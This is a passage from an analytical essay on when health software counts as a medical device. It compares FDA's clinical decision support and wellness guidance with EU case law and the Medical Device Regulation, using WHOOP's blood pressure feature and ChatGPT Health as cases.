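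In the experiment closest to actual lawmaking, Schiff and Schiff of Purdue University worked with a think tank in late 2021 to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some emails told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information, and a control group received only basic details about the think tank. The stories increased engagement by 30% relative to the control group, about as much as the expert information did. Stories about economic competition and about ethical harm worked equally well.

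Engagement here meant clicking on a fact sheet or story, or registering for or attending a webinar. These are actions by legislators' offices, so the experiment is more informative than another opinion survey, though staff members may have done some of the clicking. Interest in facial recognition also doesn't commit a legislator to any particular rule. The story about Williams included a fact that the control email lacked, so its effect can't be attributed to storytelling alone.

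### Why the legal effect could still be large

No judges, lawyers or officials classified AI systems in these experiments, so the results don't measure how much an analogy or a maker's description affects a product's legal category. Of the five policy stages in Maas's review, the results are most useful for understanding how people see an issue and least useful for understanding how courts apply the law.

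That effect could be large even if wording hardly changes public opinion, because a seller's words can count as legal evidence. In the honey case, the court relied on the seller's claims, regardless of how many customers believed them. An official may recognize that a company chose its words to avoid regulation and still have to apply a definition based on those words.

Legal categories also have sharp boundaries. A metaphor that makes readers slightly more worried about a chatbot moves average opinion slightly, but if an argument persuades a regulator that the chatbot is a medical device, the company may need clinical evidence and an outside assessment before selling it. A few people can make that decision for a whole industry. In *Brand X*, two justices could have reversed the result for every cable company by changing their votes.

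Officials may be harder to influence than survey participants because they usually have more time, hear from opponents and must explain their decisions. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour and only small effects in more realistic studies where people met competing frames. Court hearings also present competing frames, since each side has a lawyer to attack the other's comparison.

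A provider that classifies its own system faces no such opponent unless an authority checks. If the 2011 finding about early metaphors also holds for officials, the provider has a further advantage, because its description usually comes first. But this is very uncertain, because other researchers have had trouble reproducing the basic effect.

Researchers could test this by giving officials technical files that are identical except that one compares the product to a textbook and the other to a doctor, then asking for the product's legal category. The intended purpose would have to be the same in both files because it is legally relevant, and officials who gave different answers for different purposes might be applying the law correctly. A separate experiment could change only the stated purpose, to measure how far the rules let a maker choose the product's legal category.

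## When software that advises clinicians counts as a medical device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. This software gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. The reasoning resembles the developer's argument about textbooks, that a reader who can judge the advice doesn't need FDA to judge it first. But the exemption covers only software for health professionals that lets them check the basis for its recommendations.

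### The four criteria

To qualify for the exemption in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a software function must meet all four of its criteria. FDA explains how it interprets them in guidance, which isn't legally binding, but companies can use it to judge when to expect enforcement. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current version by the consultancy Innolitics, includes dozens of FDA's examples. Congress wrote no comparisons into the law, but comparing each criterion to something familiar makes it easier to understand.

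| Criterion | Familiar comparison | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system | A scanner or laboratory instrument, which FDA has long regulated | Using a radiologist's written report | Measuring a nodule on the scan itself |
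| 2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information | A patient's chart or a medical library | Using one blood glucose result | Using continuous glucose readings |
| 3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional | A colleague who offers advice, as opposed to a superior who gives orders | A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | An insulin calculator for a diabetic patient |
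| 4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it | A reference book whose sources a doctor can look up | A ranked list of cancer drugs, with the studies behind it | A ranked list of depression treatments, without the full studies |

The first two criteria sort software by its inputs. FDA concedes that single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum. For example, it places a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry on the exempt side and hourly heart-rate measurements on the regulated side.

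The third criterion depends partly on who reads the output. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, so a program could be exempt if it shows a sentence about a drug to a nurse but regulated if it shows the same sentence to a patient. FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules for the patient version.

FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose and inputs, describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and giving the doctor relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. The two programs in the table that produce ranked lists both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither,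 so it is a device even if its rankings are just as good.

### FDA's 2022 reading and its critics

FDA took a narrow view of Criterion 3 in its September 2022 guidance, which Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reproduces despite the year in its title. FDA was worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor might follow bad advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. FDA thought automation bias was more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list of options, and when the doctor has no time to consider anything else.

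FDA held that software directs a doctor's judgement, and so fails Criterion 3, if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation or supports a time-critical decision. FDA also counted a risk score as a specific output, so any program that calculates a patient's chance of having a particular disease was a medical device.

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, which includes software developers, clinical societies, healthcare providers and insurers, petitioned FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. Fox reported in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* that the coalition argued FDA had replaced the plain language of the Cures Act with its own interpretation, had given the public too little chance to comment, and would discourage innovation. The coalition wanted FDA to confirm that exempt software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment.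 According to MedTech Dive, it also asked FDA not to treat software as a device because of urgency alone. McCarty (2023) reported in *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* that Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition that July.

The coalition's best argument is based on the statute's text. Criterion 3 covers software for "supporting or providing recommendations" about diagnosis and treatment, and doesn't mention how many options the software must offer or how quickly the doctor must decide. FDA seems to have relied on the plural "recommendations", which is a weak basis for regulating a program that recommends one drug. Urgency fits better under Criterion 4, since a doctor with two minutes to act can hardly review the basis for a recommendation.

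The coalition also accused FDA of an "end run" around a procedure Congress had provided. The Cures Act lets the government regulate an exempt function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after notifying the public and taking comments. By reading the exemption narrowly, FDA avoided having to show that likelihood. FDA could answer that it needs the procedure only for software that meets all four criteria, so the objection depends on the coalition's reading of the criteria being correct.

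Critics also complained that FDA was intruding on the states' authority over medical practice. The complaint is weak for companies that sell software, but stronger for hospitals and doctors who build their own. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, told FDA that healthcare providers often create and configure the alerts in their systems, and that it was unclear who would be responsible for complying.

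In an April 2024 letter, Senator Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the Senate's health committee, asked FDA what evidence of automation bias it had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). The question about evidence was fair, because in 2022 FDA had supported its claims about automation bias with only a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference, and it did the same in 2026. That paper was about time-critical systems, so it supports the rule on urgent decisions more than the preference for lists.

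Automation bias is one reason to regulate these programs. Another is that a risk score can be wrong, and a doctor who sees "12%" on a screen may have no practical way to tell. The coalition said FDA's records showed no public health problem, but those records could easily miss one. If a program gives a falsely reassuring score and the doctor sends the patient home, people may well blame the doctor or the disease rather than the program.

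Some developers welcomed the 2022 guidance for its clarity, including Bayesian Health, which makes software for detecting sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, according to MedTech Dive. Lee, Moffett and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of devices authorized by the FDA for clinical decision support*, expected the FDA to regulate most decision support for critical illness, but noted growing doubts about whether device rules that predate modern statistical learning can ensure that predictive software is safe and effective.

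### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026, the same day it relaxed its policy on wellness products. It made a minor correction on 29 January. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails Criterion 3, so the software is a device | Still fails Criterion 3, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
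| Time-critical decision | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4, and in FDA's examples "Criterion 3 or 4" |
| Automation bias | A reason to require a list of options and to exclude urgent decisions | A reason to ask whether the doctor can really review the basis for a recommendation |
| Risk score | Always a specific output, so the software is a device | FDA deleted that statement and does not intend to enforce the rules for some longer-range scores |

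FDA chose enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation. These programs are still devices, but FDA announced that it would not enforce the rules that legally apply to them. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, saw no clear reason why FDA hadn't simply changed its reading of Criterion 3, but they pointed out that FDA can withdraw enforcement discretion later. This approach may also make a court challenge less likely. Since the end of *Chevron*, a court would no longer defer to FDA's reading of "recommendations", but a company has little reason to challenge a reading that FDA isn't enforcing.

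The law firm Covington noted that FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". The software's maker will therefore usually be the first to decide whether only one answer is appropriate, much as it does under self-classification.

FDA also reworded one of its examples. The 2022 version described a program that identifies a specific approved chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy, and FDA listed it as a device. The 2026 version describes a program that uses the same information to tell a doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which a drug is approved, and FDA lists it as exempt if the doctor can review the basis for the answer. A doctor could learn much the same thing from either program. The change goes beyond phrasing, because the new example ties the answer to the drug's approved label, which the doctor can look up. Still, a developer could probably turn the first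 program into the second by rewriting a few lines of its output.

FDA's change on urgent decisions mostly removed a duplicate. Covington describes FDA as moving the restriction from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, but it was already under both in 2022. FDA also kept its discussion of automation bias under Criterion 4, but dropped the claim that a single answer causes more bias than a list. The law firm Arnold & Porter overstated this change when it wrote, in *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), that FDA had removed the discussion.

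FDA's treatment of risk scores changed the most. FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will still regulate a program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours or uses genetic data whose relevance nobody has established. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA doesn't explain where the line falls between 24 hours and the indefinite future. They also warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

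FDA published a draft of the 2022 guidance three years before finalising it, but issued the 2026 version without first asking for public comment. Arnold & Porter think opponents might be able to challenge the 2026 version in court for that reason.

### How European courts treat purpose and function

European law has no counterpart to Criterion 4. Courts there ask what the manufacturer intends the software for and what the software does with a patient's data. They have answered these questions in disputes over quite different products.

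In *Brain Products* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a product falls outside the medical device rules if its manufacturer doesn't intend it for a medical purpose, even if it otherwise fits the definition, according to Covington (2012). The case concerned ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, which the Dutch company BioSemi sold to researchers studying cognition. Brain Products, a competitor, argued that ActiveTwo needed certification as a medical device. The legal definition at the time gave this argument some support, because one part covered products for investigating "a physiological process" and didn't mention disease.

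The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had suggested a limit. According to the Irish law firm William Fry, he thought that a product that is solely medical by nature is a device even if its manufacturer doesn't describe it as one. Otherwise, a company could keep a heart-attack detector from counting as a device by selling it as a research instrument. The question did not arise for ActiveTwo, because researchers had a genuine non-medical use for it.

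Lawyers know the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) as *Snitem*, after a French trade association for medical technology companies. France had required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem and one of its members, Philips France, asked a French court to annul the requirement, arguing that some of this software was a medical device. Companies usually argue the opposite, but here device status offered a commercial advantage because EU countries may not put extra obstacles in the way of a device that already carries the CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU requirements.

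The Court agreed with the companies. It held that software is a device if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and automatically looks for dangerous interactions, contraindications or excessive doses, even if the software never touches the patient. Software that only stores, collects or transmits data is not a device, and neither is software that merely shows the contraindications listed in a drug's instructions. The judges cited Commission guidelines that compare some software to a "digital library", which finds information without interpreting it, and say that such software is not a device.

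The same prescribing software can therefore be a medical device in Europe but not in the United States. FDA lists programs that check a patient's drugs for interactions and allergies as examples of exempt software, so long as the doctor can review the basis for the warning. The Court in *Snitem* treated such a program as a device because it analyses the patient's data, and did not consider whether the doctor could check the result. Both FDA and the Court model unregulated software on something like a library, but the European model leaves interpretation to the doctor, while the American one allows the software to interpret as long as the doctor can check its work.

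In July 2026 the Court returned to both cases' questions in a dispute over blank hospital wristbands. A German association that polices unfair competition argued that the wristbands were devices, partly by analogy with the software in *Snitem* and partly because the manufacturer had promoted them with statistics about medication errors. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the Court rejected the analogy because a blank wristband processes no patient data and generates no information for a doctor. It compared the wristbands with name badges, and held that a device needs both a medical purpose stated by the manufacturer and an objective ability to serve that purpose.

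Osborne Clarke infers that a manufacturer can't exempt a real medical device from the medical device rules by deleting the medical language. That result would be sensible, and it matches the Advocate General's view in *Brain Products*, but it doesn't follow from a test with two necessary conditions. If a manufacturer removes every statement of a medical purpose, the product fails the first condition, whatever its medical capabilities.

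### Rule 11 and the dermatology app

Once software qualifies as a device in Europe, its class depends mainly on Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if changes in vital signs could mean immediate danger. All other software is in Class I, where the maker can declare conformity without a notified body.

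A court case in Hamburg was about the word "provide". Patients used an app to photograph a skin problem and fill in a questionnaire, and a dermatologist then sent back a diagnosis and sometimes a prescription. The app's maker, which DocCheck names as Dermanostic, had classified the app as Class I. A competitor sued under German unfair competition law to challenge this self-classification. The regional court sided with the maker in January 2024 (Taylor Wessing, 2024), but the Higher Regional Court reversed that decision in June.

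The maker argued that its app merely forwarded information and did no analysis. According to *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, by the law firm CMS, the appeal court held that software can provide information without generating it, and that this information was usually the dermatologist's only basis for a diagnosis. The judges also noted that the app chose later questions based on the patient's earlier answers, so it influenced what the doctor saw. They thought a narrow reading would undermine the Regulation's aim of a high level of health protection.

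One critic, Julian Braun (2024) of the Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, a German digital health association, compared the app's questionnaire to the paper ones on which doctors already partly base diagnoses. But the app adapts its questions as the patient answers, which a paper form can't do, so the comparison fits a simple photo-sharing app better. A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* reports other critics' warning that the court's reading would put every communication program that forwards diagnostic information in Class IIa. This objection is stronger, because the court's interpretation of "provide" doesn't depend on the adaptive questionnaire. But that interpretation would cover an ordinary messaging service only if the service first qualified as a medical device, and a general-purpose service does not.

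The maker might have done better to argue that its app wasn't a medical device. In *Snitem*, the Court had excluded software whose sole purpose is to collect and transmit data, which is close to how the maker described the app. But the maker had presented the app as a device, so neither side disputed the point and the judges didn't have to decide it. The maker wanted only the duties of the lowest class, but CMS suspects that it still wanted device status so that public health insurers would pay for the app.

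In December 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the Regulation, including a new version of Rule 11 that would put more software in lower risk classes. At the end of July 2026, Osborne Clarke described draft revisions of the Regulation as still pending. Until lawmakers adopt a change, the existing rule applies, and other German courts could still interpret it differently from the Hamburg court.

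Language-model tools can also obtain European certification, and Prof. Valmed, a tool for clinicians, did so in 2025. In the United States, Covington notes, FDA has not explained how products such as medical chatbots for clinicians could meet the four criteria. FDA does mention AI among the methods that a maker might describe under Criterion 4, so using a language model doesn't in itself rule out the exemption. The difficulty is showing a doctor why the model gave a particular answer for a particular patient. Researchers have also begun to test whether chatbots stay within the criteria.

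### Sepsis software under each set of rules

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from the diagnoses, laboratory results and occasional vital signs in their record. The company could sell it as an alarm, a score for the next 24 hours, or a score for the 90 days after a planned operation. FDA specifically lists the alarm as a device in both versions of its guidance. The regulatory status of the two scores in the US follows from FDA's general statements and similar examples, and the status of all three products in Europe follows from the wording of Rule 11.

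| Version of the program | FDA, 2022 | FDA, 2026 | Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm when sepsis seems likely | Device: fails Criterion 3 | Device: fails Criterion 3 or 4 | Probably Class III |
| Score for the next 24 hours, without an alarm | Device: a risk score for an urgent decision | Device: too urgent for enforcement discretion | Probably Class III |
| Score for the 90 days after a planned operation | Device: a risk score | Probably a device that FDA would leave alone | At least Class IIa, and arguably Class III |

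The two versions of FDA's guidance lead to different results only for the 90-day score. That score resembles an example in the 2026 version, in which software estimates a patient's risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. To qualify for enforcement discretion, the company would still have to use well-established inputs and let the doctor review the basis for the score. If the company added hourly heart-rate readings, the software would be analysing a pattern and would fail Criterion 1 under either version.

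The European company could easily decide that its program qualifies as a medical device, because it analyses a patient's data to help a doctor, as the software in *Snitem* did. Its class under Rule 11 is harder to settle. A doctor who trusts a falsely low score may delay antibiotics, and the patient may die, which points to Class III. The company could argue for Class IIb because doctors would examine the patient anyway and a bad score would cause only a short delay. Rule 11's wording weakens that argument, because it refers to the harm that the doctor's decision may cause, not the software's share in that decision. The same wording makes it hard to keep even the 90-day score in a low class, because a decision about whether to operate can also be fatal.

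American lawyers disagree about how much FDA changed in 2026, and the sepsis program helps explain why. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates "incremental", which is accurate for the alarms a hospital would want on its wards. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA now reads the exemption more broadly and is more willing to leave devices alone, which better describes what changed for a company selling long-range risk scores. That company could now probably sell its 90-day score to American hospitals without FDA review, but it would need a notified body's certificate before selling it in Europe.

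## Health products sold to consumers as wellness or information

The exemption for clinical decision support covers only software for health professionals, so a company that sells to the public needs a different argument. It can say its product is for healthy living, like a fitness tracker, or that it only supplies information, like an encyclopedia. US law has an exemption for healthy-living products but none for information as such.

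### The general wellness exemption

The Cures Act excludes software from the legal definition of a device if its maker intends it for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease. FDA's own wellness policy also covers hardware. In the current version, *General Wellness* (2026), FDA says it does not intend to examine whether a low-risk general wellness product is a device, or to enforce the device rules if it is one.

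FDA's general wellness policy covers a product only if its maker intends it solely for general wellness and it poses a low risk. Claims about sleep, fitness or stress meet the first condition if they mention no disease. A maker may mention a disease if experts generally accept that healthy habits help with it, but only by saying that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. The maker of an app that tracks sleep and exercise can therefore say it may help people live well with anxiety, but an app intended to help treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy. FDA also accepts claims about improving the flow of qi, and notes that covering a product doesn't mean anyone has shown that it works.

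A product fails the risk test if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without specific controls. FDA also recommends asking whether the agency already regulates products of the same type, which was a problem for the fitness company WHOOP.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP sells a wristband that tracks things like heart rate and sleep. In May 2025 it added a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. According to WHOOP, the user calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff, and the software then estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. The user sees the same two numbers a doctor would read from a cuff. FDA met with the company twice that month. In a warning letter sent on 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), FDA took the position that WHOOP was selling an unauthorised medical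 device.

WHOOP compared its blood pressure feature with tracking respiratory rate or heart rate variability, which wearables commonly do without FDA clearance. In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, the company relied on the Cures Act and on disclaimers in the app telling members not to use the estimates for medical decisions.

FDA compared WHOOP's blood pressure feature with a blood pressure monitor. It had cleared such monitors as devices even when their labels didn't mention high blood pressure (hypertension), because it considers the measurement "inherently associated" with diagnosing that condition. In FDA's view, WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh its decision to design the feature to estimate blood pressure. FDA also pointed to the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge for readings, and to evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.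 WHOOP's website had also promised "medical-grade health & performance insights".

In *WHOOP, There It Is*, the medical technology consultant Blythe Karow objects that FDA's reasoning would make a bathroom scale a medical device, since weight is as closely associated with diagnosing obesity as blood pressure is with diagnosing hypertension. If every measurement that can help with a diagnosis counts, the exemption Congress wrote covers very little. She also points out that Garmin colours its heart rate zones, and that FDA did not say how many people were using WHOOP's feature to monitor hypertension.

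The scale is a good counterexample to FDA's "inherently associated" argument, but FDA also argued that the feature was risky. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so someone who gets falsely low readings at home may feel reassured, and a doctor who then measures a high value may attribute it to nerves. An inaccurate scale is unlikely to hide obesity in the same way. However, the low-risk test comes from FDA's policy, not from the statutory exclusion. If the feature really was wellness software unrelated to disease, the danger of a false reading would not make it a device. FDA therefore needed the "inherently associated" argument, which was the weaker of the two.

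WHOOP's publicity supported FDA's case. In an article on its website, which FDA quoted in the letter, WHOOP conceded that researchers still know little about how blood pressure affects sleep or athletic performance. If so, a member who sees a high reading learns much more about their heart than about their training. On a product page, *Rethinking Blood Pressure*, WHOOP acknowledged that blood pressure had for decades been a measure of heart health and presented it as a possible measure of performance too. Karow also noticed that WHOOP sold the feature only in its highest subscription tier, alongside features that FDA had cleared as medical devices.

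Companies usually comply after an FDA warning letter, as the genetic testing company 23andMe did in 2013 (*Whoop fights FDA over regulation of blood pressure tool*, The Boston Globe, 2025). WHOOP refused, telling FDA on 4 August that its blood pressure feature was not a device, that it would keep selling it, and that regulating it ran counter to the stated policy of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A law professor at Boston University told the Globe that the company was "playing with fire". But WHOOP had some reason to expect political support, because Kennedy had told a congressional committee only weeks before the warning letter that he would like all Americans to use wearables (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025).

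### FDA changes its position

FDA revised its wellness policy on 6 January 2026. A product with a non-invasive sensor can now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose and still count as a wellness product, if the maker intends the numbers solely for wellness and doesn't offer the product as a substitute for an authorised device. One of FDA's new examples, a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess "activity and recovery", closely resembles WHOOP's product.

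| Issue | Warning letter, July 2025 | Wellness policy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a blood pressure estimate | Inherently associated with diagnosis | Can be wellness alone, depending on the maker's claims and the product's functions |
| Risk | Not low, because a false reading can delay treatment | Low, if the values are valid |
| "Medical-grade" claims | FDA quoted one from WHOOP's website | Disqualify the product |
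| Comment on the reading | A coloured gauge showing a target range supported FDA's case | The product may suggest seeing a professional, but may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal |

FDA did not explain in the policy why it changed its view of the risk. A falsely low reading is as dangerous as before for a person with hypertension. Validation makes such readings less likely, but the maker can do the testing itself and does not have to show FDA the results before selling the product. FDA also still lists blood pressure monitors as outside the wellness policy. The main difference now between a monitor and a wristband showing the same two numbers is how the maker presents the product, a difference FDA had considered insufficient six months earlier.

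Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, described the new approach more loosely than the written policy does. According to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he said that companies "simply providing information" did not need FDA regulation unless they claimed to be medical grade, and that the market should judge the accuracy of products without that claim. The written policy requires makers that display clinical-looking values to have validated them.

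FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026 with a second letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), which cited the new policy and unspecified changes WHOOP had made to the product and its labeling. In January, Karow had found little change beyond the removal of "medical grade" and "clinical grade" claims. WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, called the letter "a major development", according to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

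WHOOP can keep selling the feature, but nobody has decided whether the company read the Cures Act correctly. FDA wrote only that it did not intend to enforce the device rules for the feature "as modified". As Latham & Watkins' *FDA Issues Updated Guidance Loosening Regulatory Approach to Certain Digital Health Tools* (2026) points out, FDA's legal powers have not changed, so future officials could return to the argument about inherent association.

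### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after FDA revised its policy (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health to the chatbot, then ask it to explain test results or help them prepare for an appointment. OpenAI stated that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026), in *Emerging shadow health systems*, note that it runs on the same model as ordinary ChatGPT, which more than 230 million people a week were already asking about health. The new elements were access to personal records and the presentation as a health product.

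ChatGPT Health began as a separate space within ChatGPT. OpenAI opened it to all US adults on 23 July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) reports that the company also moved the health features into everyday conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, users who have synced their data can ask about it anywhere in ChatGPT.

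OpenAI left users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the first release of ChatGPT Health. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributes this to local regulations that require additional compliance measures, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany* reports that the feature was still unavailable there in July. European data protection law puts heavy obligations on companies that handle medical records, which alone could explain the delay, so the exclusion is not an admission that the product is a medical device.

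### The comparison with a search engine

The best argument for leaving ChatGPT Health alone is that people have looked up their symptoms online for decades. Nordberg, Holmberg and de Heer, in *When AI Becomes a Health Advisor*, cite estimates that health makes up 5% to 7% of daily web searches, or more than a billion questions a day. Search results can be wrong, and frightened people act on them, but regulators don't treat a search engine as a medical device. A chatbot answers the same questions in prose, and its users still decide what to do. It may serve them better than a page of links because they can ask it to explain a term more simply. On this argument, the possibility of a wrong answer isn't enough to justify FDA review of a chatbot, since it would also justify FDA review of Google.

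Makary accepted this comparison. On 6 January he grouped ChatGPT with Google as "simply providing information" and said the FDA was "not going to outrun that lion". In March he told Healthcare Brew that society had decided to accept the risk that either one would occasionally give inaccurate medical information (*FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the 'AI revolution' at the agency*, 2026).

These remarks carry little legal weight. Makary made the first one a day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, so he was presumably talking about ordinary ChatGPT. His point about the lion nobody can outrun was that FDA can't realistically police every answer. That is a reason not to enforce the rules, but the answers may still be dangerous and the rules may still cover them. Makary has also since left the agency. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026)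 reports that his acting successor told Congress in July 2026 that some policies Makary had published in medical journals were not official. Those articles were about drug development, but remarks in an interview can hardly have more authority.

Comparing ChatGPT Health to a search engine also doesn't qualify it for any exemption. The wellness exclusion fits poorly because explaining someone's blood test is hard to describe as "unrelated" to disease. FDA's revised policy also disqualifies products whose interface or functions refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds. Read literally, this restriction would rule out the "may help living well with" claims that the same policy allows, so FDA may mean it only for products that display sensor readings. OpenAI therefore has to argue that ChatGPT Health doesn't meet the definition of a device because the company doesn't intend it for diagnosis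 or treatment.

### The case that ChatGPT Health is a device

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile reject that argument in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. They rely on FDA's power to look beyond the maker's words when judging a product's purpose, and note that one medical function is enough to bring a product under FDA's authority. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms. Martin and Peile argue that if it builds a health version without guardrails to stop people from seeking a diagnosis, the omission is a deliberate design choice and therefore evidence of purpose. They also distinguish ChatGPT Health from older resources such as WebMD because it tailors its answers to the user's records.

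The argument about guardrails is too broad, because it would also apply to search engines, which don't stop people from looking up a lump. A missing barrier shows that a company tolerates a use, which is weaker than intending it. The argument that OpenAI knows about the use is somewhat better, since FDA may count known uses as evidence of intent for a product like this, though it doesn't have to.

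Personalisation is a much stronger point. When someone asks what ferritin is (a protein that stores iron), the comparison with an encyclopedia works well. But a user who connects three years of blood tests and asks whether their falling ferritin matters wants medical knowledge applied to their own case, as a doctor would apply it. In *Snitem*, the EU's highest court similarly distinguished a digital library from software that analyses a patient's data.

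FDA's 2025 letter to WHOOP also supports Martin and Peile's argument. If a disclaimer couldn't change the purpose of a morning blood pressure estimate, it should be even less able to change the purpose of a product that interprets laboratory results. FDA has since stopped enforcing the rules against WHOOP, but the legal definition it based the letter on hasn't changed.

FDA could probably make a reasonable case that the functions that interpret a user's records are a device. OpenAI's best reply would be that explaining a result after a doctor has ordered the test is different from diagnosing, and a court would have to decide without deferring to FDA. Martin and Peile go too far in saying that FDA should be obliged to act. The Cures Act expressly preserves FDA's enforcement discretion, so the agency could conclude that ChatGPT Health is a device and still choose not to enforce the device requirements.

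The two policies are currently inconsistent. The maker of a wellness wristband can't have it display a message that a reading suggests hypertension, but the user can type the same reading into ChatGPT and ask whether it does.

### Whether a disclaimer can defeat a medical purpose

Chatbot companies commonly use disclaimers. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (Chua, McMahon and Kos, 2026) compares the terms of service of five of them. Google tells users not to rely on its service for medical advice, and OpenAI tells them not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. The same terms limit the companies' liability, which OpenAI caps at $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. A company would therefore want such clauses even without device rules to avoid. The statement about ChatGPT Health looks more like an answer to the device rules, because it uses the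 words "diagnosis" and "treatment", which appear in the legal definition of a device.

US regulators and courts can disregard a disclaimer, as the Duluth synthetic marijuana case showed. A disclaimer has more force in Europe, where a device's purpose depends mainly on what the manufacturer says it is. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik conclude that manufacturers can use disclaimers and product descriptions to stay outside the Medical Device Regulation, so two tools that do the same thing may be subject to different duties. A chatbot that falls outside the Regulation also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices.

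Nordberg and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden think ChatGPT Health "plainly falls within" the EU definition of a medical device, and that OpenAI seems to have worded its disclaimer to avoid that definition. "Plainly" is too strong if they mean that the chatbot's functions alone make it a device, because the EU's highest court required the manufacturer to intend a medical purpose in *Brain Products* and again in a 2026 case about hospital wristbands.

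But under the Regulation, a manufacturer's promotional material counts as well as its disclaimer. If a company advertised an app as a way to find out whether a mole is cancerous, but added in small print that the app was not for diagnosis, a court could find a medical purpose in the advertisement without examining what the app can do. OpenAI words its publicity more carefully, offering to help people understand patterns in their health and feel "prepared for important medical conversations". A European court would have to decide whether helping patients understand their own test results amounts to diagnosing or monitoring disease, and I don't think the existing cases answer that.

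The breadth of a product's purpose also affects whether it counts as a medical device. Hauglid and Mahler (2023) explain in *Doctor Chatbot* that software with too generic a purpose is not a device, and that the criteria in EU guidance include a medical use directed at individual patients. This helps ordinary ChatGPT stay outside the device rules more than it helps ChatGPT Health, whose answers can concern one person's records. However, OpenAI's decision to merge the health features into everyday chats makes the two harder to separate.

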